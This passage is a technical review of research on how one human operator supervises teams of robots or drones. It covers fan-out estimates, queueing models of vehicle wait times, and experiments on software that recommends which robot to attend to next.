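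Complete distributions did not solve the problem, because operators' behaviour changed with team size. Operators with more robots left each one alone for longer and, by the researchers' estimate, less often chose the best robot to serve. A detailed model of someone supervising two robots is therefore a poor guide to how the same person would supervise eight. Crandall and Cummings suggest taking measurements at several team sizes, so that researchers can predict how the behaviour will change. Researchers would also need to test the predictions on new people, since the same twelve people supplied both the data for the models and the results used to check them.

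### Why a team can usefully be larger than fan-out

In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2007) argued that fan-out underestimates how many vehicles a team can include. In their simulations of robots surveying an area, the maximum team size was never smaller than fan-out. They concluded that fan-out, which comes from an ideal average case, is a lower bound whenever the length or timing of tasks varies or the robots differ.

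In the earlier example, vehicles with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 40 seconds had a fan-out of 5. If these times never varied, the operator could attend to five vehicles in turn without ever being idle or making a vehicle wait. In practice the times vary, so sometimes two vehicles need help at once and sometimes none do. Adding a sixth vehicle can fill some of the operator's idle time, so the team gets more done even though each vehicle waits longer.

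A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In the model, the operator serves one vehicle at a time, and both times vary randomly around the same averages, with many short times and a few long ones (exponential distributions).

| Team | Operator busy | Vehicles working unattended, on average | Share of time each vehicle works unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vehicles, fixed times | 100% | 4.0 | 80% |
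| 5 vehicles, random times | 80% | 3.2 | 64% |
| 6 vehicles, random times | 88% | 3.5 | 59% |
| 8 vehicles, random times | 97% | 3.9 | 48% |

Adding vehicles beyond five is worthwhile if the aim is to get the most work from the team, but even five are too many if no vehicle may wait. Mau and Dolan's conclusion makes sense for a survey, where a stopped robot only loses time. It would be dangerous to apply it to aircraft that can drift into closed airspace while they wait.

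The order in which the operator serves the vehicles also matters. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan proposed a scheduling rule that aims to reduce total downtime, the time vehicles spend waiting for help and receiving it. When several vehicles are waiting, the rule generally puts the shortest job first, and it can interrupt the current job.

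Suppose an operator starts a job of length a<sub>1</sub>, and a second request, of length a<sub>2</sub>, arrives Δt later. Finishing the current job first gives a total downtime of 2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> − Δt. Interrupting it gives a<sub>1</sub> + 2a<sub>2</sub> + Δt, if the interrupted job must restart from the beginning. The operator should therefore interrupt only if a<sub>2</sub> + 2Δt is less than a<sub>1</sub>. For a 10-unit job and a 7-unit request that arrives 2 units later, finishing first gives a downtime of 25 and interrupting gives 26, so the operator should finish the first job.

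Mau and Dolan simulated 25 robots that each asked for help once, at a random moment, during a neglect time of 180 units. They counted how many robots the operator could serve in that period and compared the count with the average-based figure, NT/IT. When all interactions took about 15 units, that figure was 12. Serving robots in order of arrival gave 10.9, and the new rule gave 11.6. The gap was much wider when short, medium and long interactions were mixed:

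| Typical interaction times | NT/IT | Order of arrival | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 25 and 45 | 7.2 | 6.60 | 11.06 |
| 5, 45 and 85 | 4.0 | 3.65 | 8.40 |
| 5, 85 and 165 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 6.51 |

The operator served slightly fewer robots than the average-based figure when taking requests in order of arrival, and many more with the new rule. But counting robots served overstates the benefit of putting short jobs first, because a robot that needs 5 units of help counts as much as one that needs 165. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long jobs may wait a very long time. If the operator has to complete them eventually, serving the short ones first does not reduce the total work. In her 2007 thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau found that maximum team size can depend on how much interaction and neglect times vary and on the scheduling rule,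 which is a choice about how to run the team.

These simulations included no people. The 2006 paper assumes that the software knows or can accurately estimate how long each job will take, that all jobs are equally important and that the operator follows the suggested order. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) provides some support for the last assumption. Its experiment compared a queue that put the shortest job first with an open queue and one in order of arrival. The shortest-first queue was statistically indistinguishable from the best on every measure except missed victims, where it came between the other two. This suggests that software can schedule an operator's attention without much harm to performance, but the experiment compared only queues, so it doesn't confirm that operators can handle teams larger than fan-out.

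### When the operator misjudges the vehicle

Other researchers have criticised fan-out for being too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that it assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches between robots as the robots' performance requires and never responds to a false alarm. In 2025, Perkins and colleagues compared the two most common fan-out models with the results of a new study and found that both models' estimates were too high.

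This doesn't necessarily contradict Mau and Dolan, who asked how many robots can be on a team. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) explain in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* that their group measures how many robots are active. The same formula can underestimate how large a team can be and overestimate how many of its robots are active. In the queueing example, fan-out is 5, but expanding the team to eight still increases its output. With eight vehicles, an average of 3.9 work unattended, or about 4.8 if the one receiving help is also working. Similarly, in Crandall and Cummings's missions with eight robots, only about four were active on average.

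The two groups also make different assumptions about the operator. Mau and Dolan's simulated operator responds to requests in the order the software recommends, while Perkins and colleagues study people who have to judge for themselves how long they can leave each robot alone.

Their model therefore divides neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one operator can supervise, which they call potential fan-out. The number the operator achieves, the actual fan-out, falls further below this limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grows.

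The original formula, though not the new model, can illustrate the idea. With the same times of 10 and 40 seconds, the potential fan-out is 5. An operator who believes the robot can work alone for only 20 seconds will keep returning early and have time for just three robots. An operator who believes it can work alone for 60 seconds will return late. With five robots, each would work for 50 of every 70 seconds (if it also works during the interaction), so only about 3.6 would be active on average. Both errors reduce what the team achieves, but the distrustful operator needs evidence that the robot can cope, while the overconfident one needs an earlier alert.

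Perkins and colleagues built two simulated escape rooms to measure the two parts separately, and probably tested the model in them. The player directs robots to collect coloured letters, which serve as keys, and deliver them to locks before time runs out. In the simpler version, the player opens a view of one robot, gives it a task and estimates how long it will work independently. The overview then shows a countdown and a projected path based on that estimate, but not the robot itself. The robots travel in straight lines at fixed speeds, so the software can calculate how long each could actually work alone.

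The later version adds walls, traffic, queues of tasks and, in some trials, messages from the robots. Traffic may force a robot to change course, which makes its true independent time harder to calculate. The software estimates this time by adding how long the robot has already worked alone to how long it would need to finish its projected path without replanning. It can do this even when an operator returns to the robot early, which had been a difficulty for Olsen and Wood twenty years earlier.

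Hiding the robots makes the measurements cleaner, but it also makes the operator's estimate of when a robot will stop more important than it would be on many real displays. An operator with a live map of every drone doesn't have to guess. In both escape rooms, any activity also counts as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key counts as much as one carrying the right key.

A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), tested the new model in another setting, with uncertainty from the environment, the robots' behaviour and their interactions with people. The model was again more accurate than two earlier ones. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, its estimate still could not exceed a fixed limit, while the earlier models have no such limit. In NT/IT + 1, for instance, a very short interaction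 time produces a very large fan-out, even if the short time is only a recording error.

In his dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones across three experiments. He concludes that fan-out depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' abilities, and that greater autonomy alone does not guarantee a larger team. This would explain why a better autopilot may change little at first if operators keep checking it as often as they checked the old one.

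Despite its better fit, the model is not yet a reliable way to plan larger teams. It requires a measure of the operator's behaviour, which Crandall and Cummings found changes as the team grows. A designer who has measured how long people leave each of two drones alone still has to predict how long they will leave each of eight. The three experiments also come from the group that developed the model, so a test by other researchers, on a display that shows every vehicle, would be valuable.

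Perkins's dissertation also extends the model to commands that direct several robots at once. The older formulas don't fit these commands because they assume that each interaction serves one vehicle. Group commands let one person direct many more robots, but Perkins found that the operator is then less able to observe and direct each one.

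## How long do vehicles wait for the operator, and why?

A single wait-time figure may be enough for estimating team size, but a designer who wants to shorten the waits needs to know their causes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore divided wait time into three kinds:

- *Interaction wait*: the operator has turned to the vehicle but is still working out the problem and entering a command.
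- *Queue wait*: the operator is serving another vehicle.
- *Unnoticed wait*: the operator does not realise that the vehicle needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell call this wait time due to loss of situation awareness.

Suppose drone A finishes its route at second 0 and starts circling. The operator is free but doesn't select drone A until second 12, and sends it a new route at second 32. At second 20, drone B has a photograph ready for the operator to judge. The operator turns to it at second 32 and finishes at second 47.

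| Seconds of waiting | Unnoticed | Queue | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 12 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Drone B | 0 | 12 | 15 | 27 |

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so Cummings and Mitchell add only queue and unnoticed waits to the fan-out formula.

### Finding the waits in a log

Using the simulator's log, Cummings and Mitchell measured the interaction wait from when the operator selected a vehicle with a problem to when the operator sent it a solution. They recorded a queue wait when two or more vehicles needed attention at once and the operator went straight from one to the next. They recorded an unnoticed wait when a vehicle had a problem and the operator wasn't working on it or on any other task. Typically, the operator had forgotten to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or had let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

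Inactivity is weak evidence that the operator hasn't noticed that a vehicle needs help. In the example, the operator may have missed drone A for 12 seconds, or may have seen it at once and spent the time comparing routes, or may have decided that it could safely circle for a while. The log would be the same in each case. The opposite mistake can happen when the operator is busy. An operator working on drone A may not know that drone B needs help, but if the operator happens to turn to B next, the log shows a queue wait. The rule therefore tends to overstate unnoticed waits in quiet periods and understate them in busy ones.

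In the experiment in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009), a vehicle that reached its target waited for the operator to search its camera image. The operator could deliberately leave it waiting while re-routing a more important vehicle. Nehme therefore measured unnoticed waits only when a threat area appeared across a vehicle's path. Avoiding these areas was the operators' highest priority, so they had little reason to postpone it. This separates unnoticed waits from deliberate ones more cleanly, but for only one type of event.

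### Four aircraft and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell tested their scheme with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and the other with 13.

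The participants worked in four groups of three, each with a different display:

- The *manual* display listed the schedule in a table, and the operator gave the commands to arm and fire.
- The *passive* display showed the same schedule as a timeline.
- The *active* display also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The *superactive* display used the plain timeline, but the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

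Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds, queue waits 35.0 seconds and unnoticed waits 263.7 seconds. These appear to be totals per session, not the lengths of single waits. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The extra replanning significantly increased queue and unnoticed waits (p = 0.001 for each), but not interaction waits (p = 0.17).

The active display produced some of the shortest interaction waits, but in the harder session its users had longer queue waits (p = 0.009) and longer unnoticed waits (p = 0.046) than users of the superactive display. Cummings and Mitchell found that these operators had become absorbed in rearranging the schedule to remove the busy periods the software predicted, and had lost track of the aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the rule that a wait counts as unnoticed only when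 the operator is doing nothing else.

Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many aircraft one person could handle by 36% with the superactive display and by up to 67% with the others. Adding any wait to the formula always lowers the estimate, so only the size of the drop is informative. Everyone in the experiment supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether the lower estimates were right. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are also uncertain. The finding that aircraft waited a long time is firmer than the finding that operators had failed to notice them, because only the second depends on how the researchers interpreted inactivity.

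### The operator as the server in a queue

Queueing theory, which engineers also use to plan call centres, can show how such waits build up. In Nehme's model, the process starts with an event that needs the operator's attention. The event may come from a vehicle, for example when it reaches a target and sends an image, or from the surroundings, as when a threat area appears. The operator may also create one by deciding to improve a route that is already acceptable.

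Each event joins a queue. The operator is the only server and handles events one at a time, in the order set by the selection strategy. After the operator handles a vehicle's event, that vehicle operates alone until it generates another.

Utilisation is the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. If 24 events arrive in ten minutes and each takes 20 seconds, the operator is busy for 480 of the 600 seconds, so utilisation is 80%. If the events arrive at random, four out of five arrive while the operator is busy, often with other events already waiting.

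For random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average queue wait is S × U/(1 − U), where S is the average service time and U is utilisation. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises. With an average service time of 20 seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds at 50% utilisation, 80 seconds at 80% and 180 seconds at 90%.

This formula suits threat areas, which can keep appearing whether or not the operator has dealt with the last one. It overestimates the delay for events that depend on the operator's earlier work. A drone waiting for the operator to search one image does not fly on and send another, so Nehme models these dependent events separately. If each vehicle can have only one open request at a time, the queue can't be longer than the number of vehicles.

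The earlier queueing example, with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 40, allows each vehicle only one open request. It gives these average waits:

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Average queue wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 88% | 18 seconds |
| 8 | 97% | 33 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 51 seconds |

Going from eight vehicles to ten hardly changes utilisation but lengthens the average wait by more than half. Once operators are almost always busy, how overloaded they are can be measured by wait time but not by utilisation.

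The same utilisation can also mean different delays. At 88%, the average queue wait is 18 seconds in the table, but it would be about 75 seconds if the events came from outside and took 10 seconds each. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70%. That figure is a reasonable warning level, but it does not correspond to any fixed delay. Measured utilisation also depends on what counts as busy. Nehme's log-based figures left out monitoring and some of the time operators spent deciding where to send a vehicle, so an operator recorded at 70% was probably busier than that.

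### A delay that grows when the operator is busy

*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) adds a delay for "attention inefficiencies" to a simple queue, in which the operator notices every event immediately. The delay depends on utilisation.

Nehme's thesis details an earlier version. If a vehicle would generate its next event after z seconds, the event joins the queue after z + y(ρ) seconds, where ρ is the operator's utilisation and y(ρ) is the added delay. Nehme expected y to be U-shaped because operators with very little to do would miss events through boredom or complacency, and very busy ones would have no time to look for them.

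Both works report an experiment with 74 participants, apparently the same one. Each participant supervised five simulated vehicles online for ten minutes. One group had five identical aircraft, another had three of these aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles, and the third had two of the aircraft, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude aircraft. The high-altitude aircraft needed only a click at each target. For the other vehicles, the operator had to find an object in a camera image at each target, which took about 25 seconds. Nehme divided each session into four periods and compared utilisation in each with the time operators took to respond to new threat areas.

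In all three groups, responses were slower at 80–90% utilisation than at 60–70%. Results at low utilisation were contradictory. Operators with three aircraft and two underwater vehicles responded more slowly at 30–40% than at 60–70%, but those with three types of vehicle responded faster. Few periods had low utilisation, and a busy ten-minute session is a poor test of whether boredom slows responses. In their abstract, Donmez and colleagues report only that high utilisation goes with longer waits.

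"Attention inefficiencies" is a better name for this delay than "loss of situation awareness". An operator at 85% utilisation may respond late to a threat because they didn't see it, or because they saw it while searching an image and finished the search first. In the second case the delay is a queue wait, and a simulation that adds it to the queue wait may count it twice.

### How closely the simulation matched real operators

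Nehme ran the simulation 5,000 times for each team, using arrival and service times from that team's own sessions. The simulated averages for score, utilisation and wait before an image search all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed averages. This shows that the parts of the model fit together, but its inputs already contained much of the behaviour it reproduced.

Predicting one team's results from another's was harder. Using data from the team of three aircraft and two underwater vehicles, the simulation predicted all three averages for the team of five identical aircraft to within their confidence intervals. Its predictions of score and utilisation were less accurate for the team with three types of vehicle. It predicted that team's wait correctly, but only because two errors cancelled out. The operators spent longer on each search than the simulation assumed (27.6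 seconds instead of 24.4), which should have made the real waits longer than predicted. But they also gave searches priority over re-routing more often than it assumed, which shortened the waits.

Donmez and colleagues report that the simulation reproduced the data and predicted results for other teams more accurately when it included the utilisation-dependent delay. Nehme found a similar improvement with older data from search-and-rescue missions involving two to eight robots. Without the delay, the simulation overestimated scores for teams of four or more. Modelling the delay as a simple U-shaped curve helped only slightly. A curve with no delay between 30% and 70% utilisation and large delays at the extremes did better, but Nehme had chosen its scale to minimise the error on those same data, so some improvement was guaranteed.

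In a better test, Nehme used the simulation to recommend a change and then tried it. The simulation predicted that removing one of the five identical aircraft would shorten the average wait by about 12 seconds and lower utilisation by 8.6 percentage points. When 14 people supervised four aircraft, the average wait was 19.7 seconds shorter than in the original experiment (p = 0.014) and utilisation was 5.3 points lower (p = 0.046). The simulation also predicted that operators would find 1.6 fewer objects. They found 1.5 more, but this difference was not significant. The forecast was useful for waits, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was wrong about mission results.

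### The main cause depends on the mission

In the simulation, the average wait before a search was 39.5 seconds for the team of five identical aircraft, not counting the search itself. Queueing made up 72% of this wait, and the operator's failure to notice made up 28%. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed waits were more than seven times as long as queue waits. The difference probably comes partly from the tasks, since Nehme's operators had one 25-second search after another, while Cummings and Mitchell's had at most 13 replanning events in half an hour. The methods also differ, since Nehme's split comes from the assumed delay curve rather than a count of inactive periods in a log. Neither result supports a general claim that most waiting is unnoticed.

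Nehme used the simulation to compare ways to shorten the queue wait. Halving the search time cut the average wait by 71%, doubling the time between searches cut it by 47%, removing one aircraft cut it by 40%, and serving searches before re-routing cut it by 32%. Halving the search time has such a large effect because it shortens every job ahead of a waiting vehicle and makes the operator more likely to be free when a request arrives.

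### Mixed teams

A team with several types of vehicle can be easier or harder to supervise than a uniform one. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) simulated teams of three vehicles, each with an average interaction time of 10 seconds. The uniform team had three camera aircraft, each with a neglect time of 60 seconds. One mixed team had a surface vessel, with a neglect time of 30 seconds, in place of one camera aircraft. Another had a communications aircraft, with a neglect time of 120 seconds, in place of one. A third had both replacements.

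Mixing helped mainly when it made the operator less busy. The correlation between utilisation and performance was −0.90, but this partly reflects an assumption, because the model penalised high utilisation. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) later checked a model of this kind against an experimental case study before using it to make predictions for other mixed teams.

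In the thesis, Nehme separated the effect of variety from that of workload. The simulated team had three vehicles whose searches initially took the same average time. Nehme then made one vehicle's searches longer and another's shorter by the same amount, which left utilisation unchanged. Waits stayed close to their original level until the average search times were about 17, 28 and 39 seconds. Beyond that, waits became longer and more variable. Long jobs take up more of the operator's time, so a new request is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. A single slow type of vehicle can therefore delay the whole team even if the operator is no busier overall.

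### What an average wait leaves out

Wait time is closer to mission damage than most measures of attention. If a search drone circles for 30 seconds because nobody has given it a route, the mission loses 30 seconds of searching, whatever the operator was thinking. But a mean can hide the waits that matter most. Suppose three operators each receive ten requests:

| Operator | Waits | Mean of the requests served |
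|---|---|---|
| A | Ten of 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| B | Nine of 5 seconds, one of 155 seconds | 20 seconds |
| C | Nine of 5 seconds, one request never served | 5 seconds |

Operators A and B have the same mean wait, although B left one vehicle waiting for more than two and a half minutes. Operator C has the shortest mean wait because the longest wait never ended and was left out of the calculation. An analyst can instead treat the unserved request as a wait that lasted at least until the end of the session. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles such incomplete times. Reporting the longest wait and the number of unserved requests would also reveal the problem.

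A simulation may also underestimate how often a vehicle waits dangerously long, even when it gets the mean wait right. Waits varied less in Nehme's simulation than with real operators, because every simulated operator followed the same selection strategy and a given utilisation always added the same delay.

The harm done by each second of waiting also varies between vehicles and during a mission. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found that in maze missions like those described earlier, operators with eight robots hurried to re-route them in the last minute, often too late to save them. A ten-second wait in the middle of such a mission delays the collection of an object, but the same wait near the end can result in the loss of a robot.

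Weighting each second of waiting by the vehicle's importance helps only if the harm from waiting builds up steadily. A drone that will enter closed airspace in 40 seconds may lose nothing by waiting 30 seconds, but will commit a violation if it waits 45. For such a drone, the share of deadlines the operator meets is a better measure than the average wait.

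## Can we tell whether the operator attended to the right vehicle?

A long wait shows that a vehicle got attention late, but the operator may have had a good reason to serve another one first. To judge the choice, an analyst has to know which vehicle the operator should have chosen. Crandall and Cummings proposed a measure called percent optimal policy, the share of an operator's selections that match the best strategy. They warn that the best strategy may be impossible to know, although a model can approximate it in some settings.

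Scoring the operator's choice requires a model of the mission because the right choice depends on what happens next. Suppose drone A is hovering until the operator judges its photograph. Drone B will enter closed airspace in 25 seconds unless the operator re-routes it, which takes 10 seconds. If judging the photograph takes 12 seconds, the operator should serve A first, because B still gets its new route after 22 seconds and A doesn't have to wait. If judging takes 20 seconds, serving A first lets B enter closed airspace. The analyst therefore has to know how long each task takes, how each drone behaves while it waits, and how bad a violation is compared with a delay.

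### Building a model from the log

Crandall and Cummings published such a model with Nehme in 2009. It is a fuller version of the simulation they had used to predict results for different team sizes. It describes each vehicle by its state, such as waiting for a destination or heading for an exit along a known path. At every time step, the log records each vehicle's state and which vehicle, if any, the operator is serving.

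In their worked example, the operator serves vehicle 1 for three steps, serves no vehicle for two steps, and then turns to vehicle 3. This short stretch provides a sample for each of the model's four parts:

| Part of the model | What it describes | Sample from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | How a vehicle's state changes while the operator serves it | Vehicle 1 spends one step in state 1, then two in state 2 |
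| Neglect | How its state changes after the operator leaves | Vehicle 1 spends three more steps in state 2, then three in state 3, until the operator returns |
| Switching time | How long the operator takes to select the next vehicle | Two steps |
| Selection strategy | Which vehicle the operator selects, given the states of all of them | The operator selects a vehicle in state 1 when one vehicle is in state 2 and two are in state 1 |

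The switching times include any time the operator spent just watching, because we can't tell watching from deciding in the log. The number of states is a compromise, because a model with too few treats different situations as the same, and one with too many has hardly any samples of each. Crandall and Cummings used 22 states.

To simulate what a vehicle does next, the software randomly draws a recorded sequence that began in the same state. It is more likely to draw one from a similar point in the mission. Each sequence has a weight of exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is the difference in mission time, and its chance of being drawn is its weight divided by the total. Crandall and Cummings set ν to 10 seconds, so a sequence from 10 seconds earlier or later has 61% of the weight of one from the same moment, and one from 20 seconds away has 14%. For switching times and selections, the software also compares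 the states of the whole team.

In each simulated mission, the software repeats the same cycle. It draws a switching time and lets every vehicle carry on for that long. It then selects a vehicle, simulates an interaction with it, and draws a new neglect sequence for it. Averaging 5,000 such missions gives the expected result.

Crandall and Cummings tested the model on 64 people in the maze missions described earlier, in which robots fetch objects from a building before it blows up. One group of 16 had no extra help. For the second group, software suggested two possible cities during each map search, and the suggestions were right 70–75% of the time. The third group's robots could choose their own destinations after waiting 15 seconds, and the fourth group had both kinds of help.

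The researchers built the model from the first group's logs, then edited the samples to imitate each kind of help. For example, they shortened the map searches by about five seconds, the saving they had measured in a separate trial. Of the model's 24 predictions of objects collected and robots lost, 22 fell within the 95% confidence interval of the observed average. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of changes to the interface or the robots. It is weaker evidence about changes to the operator's choices, because none of the three kinds of help dictated them.

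### A priority order for each minute

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, used the same model to look for a better selection strategy. They replaced the operators' observed choices with other strategies, left the other three parts unchanged and compared the simulated scores. Because the number of possible strategies is infinite, they let the strategy change only once a minute and sorted the robots into five groups:

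- *Assign*: the robot is outside the building, or nearly so, and needs a destination.
- *Pick up*: the robot has reached an object, or nearly so, and needs the operator to do the map search.
- *Idle*: the robot has stopped inside the building, away from any object.
- *Replan*: the robot is moving, but would benefit from a better route or destination.
- *Good progress*: the robot is moving well towards its goal.

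A strategy then consisted of an order of priority for each of the eight minutes. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible orders per minute and 24<sup>8</sup>, or about 110 billion, strategies. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. It simulated 35 strategies at a time, kept the best two, and created the rest of the next generation by altering or combining strategies from the current one, choosing higher-scoring strategies more often.

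For eight robots, the search produced the following order, according to a 2008 report on the same work by Crandall and Cummings:

| Minute | Serve first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replan | Assign | Idle | Pick up |
| 2 | Idle | Assign | Pick up | Replan |
| 3 | Pick up | Idle | Replan | Assign |
| 4 | Assign | Idle | Pick up | Replan |
| 5 | Idle | Pick up | Assign | Replan |
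| 6 | Replan | Idle | Pick up | Assign |
| 7 | Idle | Replan | Pick up | Assign |
| 8 | Idle | Pick up | Replan | Assign |

Much of the recommended order makes sense. It gives sending more robots into the building the lowest priority in the last three minutes, because a robot that goes in late may not get out. The operators whose data went into the model often did the opposite. With eight robots, they sent too many in during the sixth and seventh minutes, which led to the last-minute rush described earlier. The recommended order also gives replanning a low priority from the second minute to the fifth, which leaves the operator free for jobs the robots can't do themselves.

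Other parts of the order are harder to explain. Assigning destinations moves from last place in the third minute to first in the fourth, then to third in the fifth. Crandall and colleagues could not say why replanning should come first in the opening minute, when operators normally concentrate on sending robots in. The 2008 report calls the strategy "recommended" rather than optimal because the search covered only a simplified set of strategies.

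The model predicted that if operators had followed this order, they would have collected over one more object per mission, lost less than half as many robots, and scored nearly three points higher.

The researchers also used the model to test how far the recommendation depended on their assumptions. It remained the best strategy they could find when they halved or doubled the switching time, or changed the value of a robot relative to an object. It was no longer the best when they made large changes to the time needed for a map search. Operators who search much faster or slower than average should therefore follow a different order, so the right choice may differ between operators.

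### Free choice, recommendations and automatic selection

Crandall and colleagues then tested the recommended order on 12 people who had never used the simulator. After training and practice, each person supervised eight robots in three test missions, one for each way of selecting a robot:

- In *manual* mode, the operator chose freely, with the usual warnings about robots that needed help.
- In *guided* mode, the software highlighted the recommended robots in orange, but the operator could select any robot.
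- In *auto* mode, the operator clicked "Next" and the software selected a robot according to the recommended order. The operator could reject a robot by unticking a box beside it.

| | Manual | Guided | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections that matched the model | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| The same, with chance set to 0% | About 29% | About 43% | Over 93% |
| Average interaction, compared with manual | – | About 0.6 s longer | About 1.6 s longer |

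Selecting robots at random would have matched the model 30% of the time. This is well above one in eight because several robots can be in the highest-priority group, and choosing any of them counts as a match. The second row therefore shows the scores rescaled so that random selection gives 0% and perfect agreement gives 100%. On this scale, operators choosing on their own were much closer to random selection than to perfect agreement with the model.

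The chance level also depends on team size. With only two robots, a random choice matches the model at least half the time. Crandall and Cummings found that operators made optimal choices less often as teams grew, but some of that fall may reflect the lower chance level in larger teams rather than worse judgement.

Operators' average score was lowest in auto mode, although the three modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.609). If the recommended order had been as good as the model predicted, operators should have scored clearly higher in auto mode.

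Operators rated their mental workload lower in auto mode than in manual mode (p = 0.020) or guided mode (p = 0.002). But eight of the 12 liked auto mode least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't select the robot they wanted. Eight liked guided mode best.

Nine of the 12 people did not consider the recommendations ideal or important. One ignored them in guided mode because they were confusing, and another decided the penalty for ignoring them was small. In auto mode, three people turned some of them off, and others said they would have done so if they had remembered how. Yet several people said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. For them, the highlighting worked partly as an alert, which can reduce the time a robot waits unnoticed even if the operator disagrees with the software's priorities.

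### Why the predictions failed

The first predictions for auto mode were wrong because someone had upgraded the computer since the earlier study, and the mouse's scroll wheel had become more sensitive. Operators could move around the map faster, so the average search took 15 seconds instead of 20 and scores rose substantially.

When Crandall and colleagues put the new search time into the model, it still overestimated the number of objects collected in auto mode and predicted less than half the number of robots actually lost. At least part of the remaining error came from interaction times, which the researchers had assumed would not change. In auto mode, operators took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than in the earlier study. At 50 interactions per mission, for example, the extra time would total 80 of the 480 seconds available.

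The researchers' explanation is that operators who choose a robot already know something about its situation. When the software chooses, operators sometimes have to work this out afterward. Some of the work of choosing therefore helps the operator with the next task, and automatic selection may only postpone it.

Once the model included the longer interaction times, its predictions for both objects and robots fell well within the 95% confidence intervals. This supports the explanation, but it is not an independent test, because those times came from the same missions as the results. To predict whether automatic selection will work, a designer would need the times before building it.

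### What agreement with the model says about performance

The experiment gives good reason not to treat agreement with a model as proof that an operator allocated attention well. Agreement rose from about 50% in manual mode to over 95% in auto mode, but the score did not visibly improve. The strategy was best only under the model's assumptions, and one of these failed as soon as the software began to enforce the strategy.

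With 12 people and one test mission per mode, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit or a real loss, so it doesn't show that the choice of vehicle is unimportant. The statistical test also seems to have treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had flown them, which counts differences in skill as noise. Since each person used all three modes, the test could have compared each person's results across the modes.

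The experiment's auto mode also changed both which robots got attention and who chose them, so a benefit from the first change could have cancelled out harm from the second. To separate these effects, researchers could have the software choose the robots in both conditions, using the recommended order in one and a random order in the other. Operators would then have to familiarize themselves with an unfamiliar robot equally often in each condition, so a difference in scores would be better evidence about the order.

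Percent optimal policy also gives every mismatch the same weight, which would be a weakness even if the model were perfect. An operator who matches the model 19 times out of 20 but loses a robot through the one mismatch can score higher than an operator who often chooses the second of two almost equally good options and loses almost nothing. A more informative score would simulate the rest of the mission after the operator's choice and after the best one, and measure how much worse the expected result is after the operator's choice. This score would still depend on the accuracy of the model.

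### Later tests of optional advice

*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a judgment of the operator's attention depends on the strategy used as the standard. In a simulated warehouse, ten robots brought goods to packing stations while one person packed orders, cleared fallen products and dealt with stuck robots. Software suggested one task at a time, and the person could ignore its suggestions.

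Finding the optimal strategy would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers used a short look-ahead. The software estimated how many orders the warehouse would fill after each possible action and recommended the action with the best expected result. One version considered only the next action, and others considered sequences of two or three. The researchers could not get a four-action version to run efficiently in their setting.

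Computer science students filled more orders with the two-action version of the adviser than with the one-action version, an average of 25 out of 26 compared with 23.8 (p < 0.05). But they accepted only 80.6% of the two-action version's advice, compared with 91.6% for the one-action version. Ranking the two groups by how often they accepted advice would therefore have put the group that filled fewer orders first.

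Students from other subjects accepted over 98% of the advice from both the two-action and the three-action versions, but they filled more orders with the three-action version (21.2, against 18.4 with the two-action version, p < 0.05). These totals aren't comparable with those of the computer science students because the researchers had changed the sequence of orders and malfunctions.

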